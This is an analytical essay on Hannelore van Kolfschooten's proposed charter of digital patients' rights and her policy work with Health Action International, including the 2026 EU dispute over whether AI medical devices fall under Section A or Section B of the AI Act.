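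Van Kolfschooten took the new rights from existing proposals in other fields. She chose those that respond to common threats, rest on important social values and could win agreement in the EU. The right to refuse automated decisions comes from the ethicists Ploug and Holm. It goes further than Article 22 because it also covers tools that only advise a doctor, and because patients who refuse would keep access to treatment with less AI or none. The patient with the skin lesion could ask for a diagnosis without the software, at least "under certain circumstances", which van Kolfschooten does not define.

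This right could be expensive to provide, since hospitals would have to maintain a second way of working and keep their staff in practice. In some cases it may be impossible to provide. Van Kolfschooten notes in the Article 22 paper that surgeons may be unable to perform some very precise robotic operations by hand.

The right to meaningful human contact addresses the fear that care robots and other technology will replace human company, especially for older people. The Rathenau Institute, a Dutch technology assessment body, had suggested it in 2017. Digital health literacy means the knowledge and skills to understand digital tools and their risks. Van Kolfschooten treats it as a collective right and stresses that patients should not be responsible for achieving it. The right of access to new technologies would let patients share in the benefits of those generally available to the population,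 but would not entitle anyone to a particular device. It partly answers the criticism that she overlooks the harm of going without AI, since patients could complain about being excluded from a useful tool as well as being exposed to a bad one.

Mental privacy, or control over one's own brain data, has the weakest justification. Citing a 2017 article, Van Kolfschooten writes that the law does not currently treat brain information in itself as personal data. But the GDPR defines personal data as any information about an identifiable person, which includes a hospital's brain recording of a named patient. Such a recording is also health data, and she herself lists the GDPR's article on sensitive data as a legal basis for the new right. The new right could still add protection against the use of brain data to infer a patient's thoughts or emotions.

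Van Kolfschooten adds no new right to the remedy group, although she stresses how hard it is for patients to prove that AI harmed them. A right to obtain evidence such as the training data, or a rule requiring the hospital or manufacturer to prove that the AI did not cause the harm, would address this problem directly.

She describes the new rights differently in *Wie beschermt de patiënt bij AI-gestuurde zorg?*, a 2025 MemoRad article for Dutch radiologists. Her examples there are explainable algorithms, human intervention in AI-supported decisions, and protection from automated discrimination. The charter has no separate right to explainability, although such a right might be among the most useful for the patient with the skin lesion.

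### From recommendation to regulation

In the long term, Van Kolfschooten favours a regulation, which would apply directly throughout the EU. She rejects a directive because member states could implement it differently, preserving the variation she wants to reduce. Nor does she propose changing the EU treaties, which would need every member state's approval. Given the political climate, she would start with a recommendation by the Council, where the member states' governments meet. It would not be binding, but it could guide governments and help courts interpret existing rights. She acknowledges that it would lack the democratic backing of the European Parliament.

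The charter would apply to EU institutions, and to member states only when they implement EU law. Van Kolfschooten considers this broad enough because EU law already covers medical devices, health data and clinical trials. But this scope fits poorly with her argument that patients' rights must also bind private actors, such as large technology companies. A regulation, unlike a recommendation, could impose duties on them directly, as the GDPR does. The charter also defines healthcare as services provided by health professionals, so it may not cover someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain and never contacts a doctor, even though van Kolfschooten now regards such chatbots as a public health problem.

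The EU's limited powers over healthcare would be an obstacle to a binding version of the charter. Van Kolfschooten says the legal basis would depend on the charter's final content, and suggests combining the EU's powers over the internal market, public health, data protection and discrimination. One precedent is the 2011 directive on patients' rights in cross-border healthcare, which the EU adopted under its market and health powers. But that directive is about people who seek treatment in another member state, and a right to human contact in a local nursing home has a much weaker link to the market. The rules on automated decisions have a firmer basis because the EU can legislate on personal data. A regulation limited to those rules would be easier to defend in court than one covering all nineteen rights.

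### Objections from the neurorights debate

Van Kolfschooten takes the main objections to her proposal from the debate on "neurorights", proposed human rights against the misuse of brain technology. Some critics say that existing rights already protect freedom of thought, equality and privacy. Others would rather enforce those rights or write more precise laws, and the legal philosopher Christoph Bublitz warned that new rights could devalue existing ones. She accepts that people could raise the same objections to digital patients' rights.

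Van Kolfschooten responds to the claim that existing rights suffice by arguing that specific rights make harm to patients easier to see and give courts something to apply. Her argument is most convincing for the right to refuse AI and still receive care, since she finds no existing right that guarantees this. It is less convincing for mental privacy, and digital health literacy may depend more on teaching and funding than on a legal right.

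She largely agrees with the critics about enforcement. She writes that formal recognition "cannot stand on its own", and alongside the charter she wants specific rules for AI in healthcare and ways for patients to go to court. She also says enforcement of the GDPR is often lacking, which makes a non-binding recommendation look like a modest first step. She does not directly answer the worry about devaluation. That risk seems small for rights that clarify how consent or confidentiality applies to AI. It is greater if governments can sign a list of nineteen rights and postpone the laws that would enforce them.

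### A questionnaire for hospitals

Hospitals could use another of her proposals, a patients' rights impact assessment, without waiting for the EU. She first presented it to the Dutch health law association in April 2024, in *Artificiële intelligentie in de ouderenzorg*, and outlined it in English in *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2025). The tool is a self-assessment questionnaire to inform decisions about using AI in elderly care, where staff shortages make the technology attractive. She wants it to help institutions, health professionals and informal carers, who have to interpret several overlapping laws with little guidance for their sector.

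The questionnaire would fill a gap in the AI Act. As adopted in 2024, the Act requires public bodies and private providers of public services to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use certain high-risk systems. Like the right to an explanation, this duty depends on Annex III and so generally does not cover AI medical devices. But the questionnaire is a self-assessment, so it relies on the honesty of an institution that may already want to buy the product. It would protect patients better if the hospital had to publish its answers or let patients' representatives challenge them.

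Van Kolfschooten has since put more emphasis on practical measures of this kind. *Using AI in Healthcare* (Van Kolfschooten, Smits and colleagues, 2025) lists questions for healthcare providers. In January 2026 she recommended that radiologists develop professional guidelines and learn more about AI, in addition to supporting a charter (AuntMinnieEurope, *How can radiology protect patients' rights in era of AI?*).

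The charter has attracted little published discussion. One exception, from outside Europe, is *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation* (Nord-Bronzyk, Ng and colleagues, 2026), which recommends that Singapore clarify patients' rights concerning AI. It cites the charter as an example and mentions the rights to refuse automated decisions and to have meaningful human contact. But it describes the charter as something "being done in the EU", which makes one scholar's proposal sound like a plan by the EU institutions.

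## Work with Health Action International and the dispute over medical AI rules

Van Kolfschooten has done much of her policy work with Health Action International (HAI), a Dutch non-profit that campaigns for access to safe and affordable medicines. The European AI & Society Fund's *Health Action International (HAI)* records two grants for HAI's work on AI: €270,000 from April 2021, the month the Commission proposed the AI Act, and €114,990 from July 2024. The first paid for campaign material on the Act, efforts to put more health AI in the high-risk category, and work to "debunk" the industry's case for exempting health technology. The second went towards campaigning on EU law, Dutch technical standards and AI in elderly care. HAI therefore already had a settled position when the later dispute began, as did the industry associations.

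Van Kolfschooten signed the first joint articles as a doctoral researcher. By December 2024 her title was AI consultant to HAI, according to *Artificial Intelligence in mental healthcare*, a study for the campaign group Mental Health Europe (Gooding, van Kolfschooten and Centola, 2024). She writes policy papers for HAI, many with its researcher Janneke van Oirschot, and represents it on the Commission's advisory forum.

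### From campaigning to explaining the Act

In August 2022, members of the European Parliament were considering some 3,000 amendments to the draft AI Act. In *Health protection is non-negotiable in the AI Act negotiations*, an article for the news site Euractiv, van Kolfschooten and van Oirschot asked them to treat health as a special case. They argued that patients are vulnerable, that mistakes can injure or kill them, that companies and health services collect far more health data than before, and that these data have a long history of bias. They wanted more health uses on the high-risk list, an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights, and a ban on systems that disadvantage people because of their health.

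The final Act includes a fundamental rights assessment and treats emergency triage and health insurance pricing as high-risk, but it does not include the general ban they proposed. Governments, companies, academics and other campaigners were also pressing the negotiators, so the overlap does not show that the article influenced the Act.

Van Kolfschooten, van Oirschot and Claudia Nicastro, an HAI intern, then disputed five industry claims in *Five “Big MedTech” Myths about Medical AI Debunked* (2023). They argued that the MDR does not protect patients well enough because it has no specific provisions on AI and does not explicitly aim to protect fundamental rights. They answered the warning that more rules would delay lifesaving devices by saying that a device saves lives only if it works, and that medicines face much stricter rules although medical AI may be just as risky. They also rejected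 the ideas that wellbeing apps pose no threat to rights, that safety matters more than privacy, and that rules designed to encourage innovation will produce good care.

"Debunked" is too strong for some of this. The reply about delay does not show that extra rules would leave effective devices unaffected, and whether safety matters more than privacy is a value judgement. The authors also trace the idea about wellbeing apps to the AI Act itself, so it is not really an industry myth. Their point about the limits of the MDR is stronger, and it became central to the dispute in 2026.

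Once the Act was in force, van Kolfschooten and van Oirschot explained its practical consequences in the *Health Policy* article *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act (2024)*. An AI medical device is high-risk if device law requires a notified body to check it, which generally means class IIa or above on a scale from I to III. Its developer must manage risks, check data quality, keep technical records and design it so people can oversee it. Clinicians and hospitals that use the device must follow the instructions, assign oversight to qualified staff, enter suitable data, monitor the system and report serious incidents.

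A hospital can have both sets of duties. During the COVID-19 pandemic, several hospitals used their own patient data to train AI systems for triage. Under the Act, a hospital that did this would also have to meet the developer's obligations, as would a public health authority that introduced its own high-risk system.

Van Kolfschooten and van Oirschot welcomed the rules on data but found the Act too general for healthcare. Wellbeing apps face little more than transparency rules. The fundamental rights assessment requires users of AI to identify risks but does not clearly require them to decide whether those risks are acceptable, and it may not bind private healthcare providers in every country. They asked the EU's AI Office and the board of member states to extend the assessment to all uses in healthcare and to develop guidelines for the sector. They did not mention that the assessment generally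 leaves out AI medical devices, which is a larger gap. But the article is more accurate on patients' individual rights than her charter paper, because it distinguishes the right to complain from the right to an explanation.

### Mental health and the banned uses

Van Kolfschooten and van Oirschot then wrote *When People Become Data Points* (2025), a Health Action International policy brief on mental healthcare. They distinguish harms to individuals, groups and society. A chatbot may give dangerous advice to a person in crisis, biased training data may produce tools that fail a whole group, and errors and opaque decisions may undermine trust and discourage people from seeking care. Their examples include Woebot, a therapy chatbot that mishandled users' disclosures of abuse, and BetterHelp, an online therapy company involved in a controversy over data sharing.

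Their most demanding proposal is national certification based on clinical trials, similar to the approval of medicines. National requirements could conflict with the EU's harmonised product rules, but an EU-wide requirement would avoid this. They also propose price caps, public audits, a new regulator and an end to the use of disclaimers to escape regulation. They do not estimate the costs or say which measures should come first.

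In 2026, van Kolfschooten examined how each of the Act's bans on AI uses applies to healthcare. The bans took effect in February 2025, and companies that break them risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Nobody may use software to infer patients' sexual orientation from their faces, or a digital companion that exploits older people's loneliness to sell them unnecessary health services. A health insurer may score a customer's health risks, but a bank that used the score to judge the customer's creditworthiness would probably break the law.

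Her main concern is the exceptions for medical purposes, which she argues expose psychiatric patients, children with developmental disorders and people in institutions to techniques that are unacceptable for everyone else under the Act. She would allow an exception only if the treatment required it, a less intrusive design would not work, and the benefit outweighed the loss of autonomy. She would also let patients refuse without losing access to care.

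One objection is that therapists also deliberately influence their patients' behaviour. Van Kolfschooten replies that a therapist does so for a limited time and is accountable for it, whereas software can influence many people continuously without their noticing. This difference is a good reason to regulate covert influence strictly, though it applies less to an app that openly reminds someone to take their medication.

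She overstates the ban on inferring emotions, which covers only workplaces and educational institutions. Her opening example is a hospital that scans patients' faces for anger to decide how quickly to treat them. She says the Act prohibits this, but this particular ban would not stop the hospital. Outside those two settings, the Act treats emotion recognition as high-risk. She also says that no therapeutic aim can justify inferring emotions, but later accepts that such tools may be justified in diagnosing autism.

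### Section A or Section B

The 2026 dispute was about Annex I of the AI Act, which divides EU product laws into two sections. The MDR and IVDR are in Section A, so the Act's high-risk duties apply directly to AI medical devices. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to products under Section B, such as cars and aircraft, and the EU has to write any further AI requirements into the laws for those products.

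The Commission had made two proposals that were hard to reconcile. Its Digital Omnibus would have delayed the high-risk duties but left medical devices in Section A. In December 2025, a different department proposed a revision of the MDR and IVDR that would move devices to Section B. Palmieri and Nolte explain in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Simplification or Back to Square One* that devices would still be labelled high-risk, but the duties would no longer apply unless the Commission reintroduced them through later acts. The Commission had proposed no such acts when they wrote.

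In March 2026, two committees of the European Parliament included the Section B idea in their amendments to the Omnibus. On 24 March, in Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk*, van Kolfschooten, Barry Solaiman and Daria Onitiu, a researcher in technology regulation, urged members to reject it.

They argued that patients need safeguards now because doctors already use AI, and that nobody could guarantee when the Commission would add requirements to device law or what these would contain. This exaggerates the immediate difference between the two options, because the high-risk duties for devices were not due until August 2027 and the Commission had already proposed postponing them for up to a year. The difference in March 2026 was that these duties had a date and any requirements added to device law did not.

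They also argued that device law requires tests of safety and performance but does not fully address biased training data, opaque systems or unequal results between groups of patients. Van Kolfschooten had described these risks in her work on health inequity. According to Palmieri and Nolte, the EU bodies that coordinate AI and medical device policy have also acknowledged in official guidance that the MDR and IVDR do not explicitly address risks specific to AI.

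Their strongest argument was that the AI Act gives duties to those who use a system, such as hospitals, whereas device law is mainly about manufacturers. A product certificate cannot show whether a hospital trains its staff or notices when the product starts to perform badly. Section B would have left these matters largely to national law and professional standards.

Finally, they warned that moving AI rules into separate product laws would create inconsistent standards and years of uncertainty, which could itself slow the adoption of AI. Palmieri and Nolte add that manufacturers could suffer too. The Commission might reintroduce requirements abruptly and force costly redesigns, and companies that had invested in reducing bias would have to compete with those that had done the minimum.

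The Standing Committee of European Doctors (CPME) and the hospital federation HOPE made the same demand in an open letter to lawmakers, which ICT&health's *CPME* (2026) reported on 23 March. Two days later, in CPME's *‘Move fast and break things’ must not endanger patient safety* (2026), the committee's AI rapporteur, Christian Lovis, said that generative AI needs tailored rules, including human oversight, because it may answer the same prompt differently each time. Parliament nevertheless adopted a position in favour of Section B before the end of the month.

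### The industry's case

MedTech Europe, the association of medical technology companies, welcomed Parliament's position. It wanted the EU to keep AI safeguards but let companies meet them through device law alone. *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* (Olbrechts, 2026), the association's case for the change, gives the example of a company that makes software for detecting cancer in pathology samples. Device law already requires the company to show that the software is clinically valid, manage its safety throughout its life and monitor it after sale. Olbrechts argues that a separate procedure for the AI would repeat this work without adding a meaningful safety check.

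In its *Digital Omnibus Consultation* (2026), MedTech Europe points out, for example, that the AI Act and device law use different tests for when a software update requires a new assessment. A company that improves its algorithm could therefore need a new certificate under one law but not the other. There is also a shortage of notified bodies with AI expertise, and many member states had not yet appointed the authorities that approve them. Patients might then wait longer for improvements to tools their hospitals already use.

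These are good reasons to align the definitions and combine the assessments. The Act already places the AI checks within the device assessment, and the Omnibus proposal allowed notified bodies to apply once for approval under both laws. But MedTech Europe is right that the duplication remains, since a company must still satisfy two sets of requirements. Its own proposal on timing, though, could have delayed the high-risk duties indefinitely, because they would have started two years after standards, guidance and enough notified bodies were in place.

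Olbrechts says that the safeguards would "remain intact" under Section B, but they would have depended on new requirements in device law. He acknowledges that this could leave a period in which neither set of rules clearly applied, says that MedTech Europe shares the concern, and asks the Commission to act quickly. The two sides largely agreed about this danger and disagreed mainly about whether to trust the Commission to avoid it.

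The industry also warns that regulation keeps useful products out of Europe. *Simplification* (2025), a position paper by the German industry association BVMed, says that many established devices could disappear from the EU market. In *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), one of whom works for Philips, cite manufacturers' reports that they have delayed, cancelled or discontinued products, and that some are considering leaving the EU. These reports mainly concern the MDR and cannot show what the AI Act will cost, because its high-risk duties have not yet started. MedTech Europe's comments on the Act give no figure for that cost either, but companies that have struggled with the MDR have some reason to fear the AI Act.

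OpenEvidence's withdrawal is more directly relevant because the company cited the AI Act. But it left before the high-risk duties applied, so it was either anticipating them or reacting to other parts of the Act. When ICT&health asked van Kolfschooten about the case in August 2026, she agreed that regulation should not create unnecessary barriers, but said that a tool designed for American healthcare cannot simply be moved to Europe, where health systems work differently. These differences are a reason to adapt and test such a tool, but they do not show that European doctors are better off without it.

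She does not see innovation and precaution as opposites, and told ICT&health that meaningful innovation in healthcare depends on trust, which depends on robust safeguards. Many doctors in the United States have adopted OpenEvidence even though the country has no equivalent of the AI Act, which is some evidence against her view. However, patients may be more cautious than their doctors, and a widely used tool is not necessarily safe.

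### What the EU decided

Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 7 May 2026 that kept medical devices in Section A, as the Council wanted. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) says the association had sought a different outcome. Van Kolfschooten cannot take credit for the result, because she and her co-authors had addressed their brief to members of Parliament, who did the opposite of what it asked, and doctors, hospitals and rights groups were making the same case as the brief.

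The resulting law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moves only machinery to Section B. Its text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), keeps AI medical devices in the high-risk regime but postpones the related duties from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Commission may limit particular duties where device law offers equivalent or better protection, as long as overall protection does not fall. It must specify by 2 August 2027 which duties and systems this covers.

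It may limit duties including risk management, data governance and human oversight, but not the Article 26 duties of hospitals and other deployers. Van Kolfschooten and her co-authors therefore got what they wanted on their strongest point. But the regulation also weakens the separate duty on AI literacy. Organisations must now support their staff in learning about AI, and need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

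Van Kolfschooten told ICT&health that the result was "positive for patients" and struck "a much better balance" between reducing duplication and keeping safeguards. She accepted targeted exceptions, a more conciliatory position than that of the 2023 article on industry myths, which called for stronger regulation. She also thought it sensible to give organisations time to prepare, but warned that a long delay would create uncertainty and postpone important protections.

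The transitional rules are another reason to worry about delay, one she did not mention. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties start has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A company that sells a device to private clinics in July 2028 could therefore avoid the high-risk duties as long as it does not significantly change the design. The extra year allows more devices to enter the market on these terms, which give their makers a reason not to improve them.

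### The revision of device law

The EU could still move medical devices to Section B even though lawmakers rejected the transfer in the Omnibus, according to Freyer and colleagues' account of the situation in late August 2026. The Commission's proposal to revise the MDR and IVDR, COM(2025) 1023, originally included the transfer, and negotiations continue. MedTech Europe responded to its defeat in May by calling the revision the "critical vehicle" for its demands. The law firm Taylor Wessing also expects the revision to become the main forum for the question.

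On 25 November, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that Parliament would vote on the revision in December. Parliament's public health committee has now adopted its position, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal, with some changes. Where medical devices will end up is still undecided, because Parliament must agree on a text with the Council, which insisted on Section A in May.

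In a review article on both reforms, van Kolfschooten, Solaiman and Onitiu argue that the Section B approach would separate the high-risk label from the safeguards that give it meaning and create uncertainty about who is responsible when medical AI causes harm. Their objections to the Omnibus amendments therefore also apply to the device revision.

The revision could also remove some AI tools from the high-risk regime without a change to Annex I. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is now usually in class IIa or higher, so a notified body checks it and the AI Act treats it as high-risk. The Commission proposes to make class I the default for medical software and reserve the higher classes for more serious uses. A tool that dropped to class I would generally be exempt from both the notified body's check and the high-risk duties. Freyer and colleagues expect this to be rare under the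 current wording, but warn that the boundary is vague and that classification mistakes would become more dangerous.
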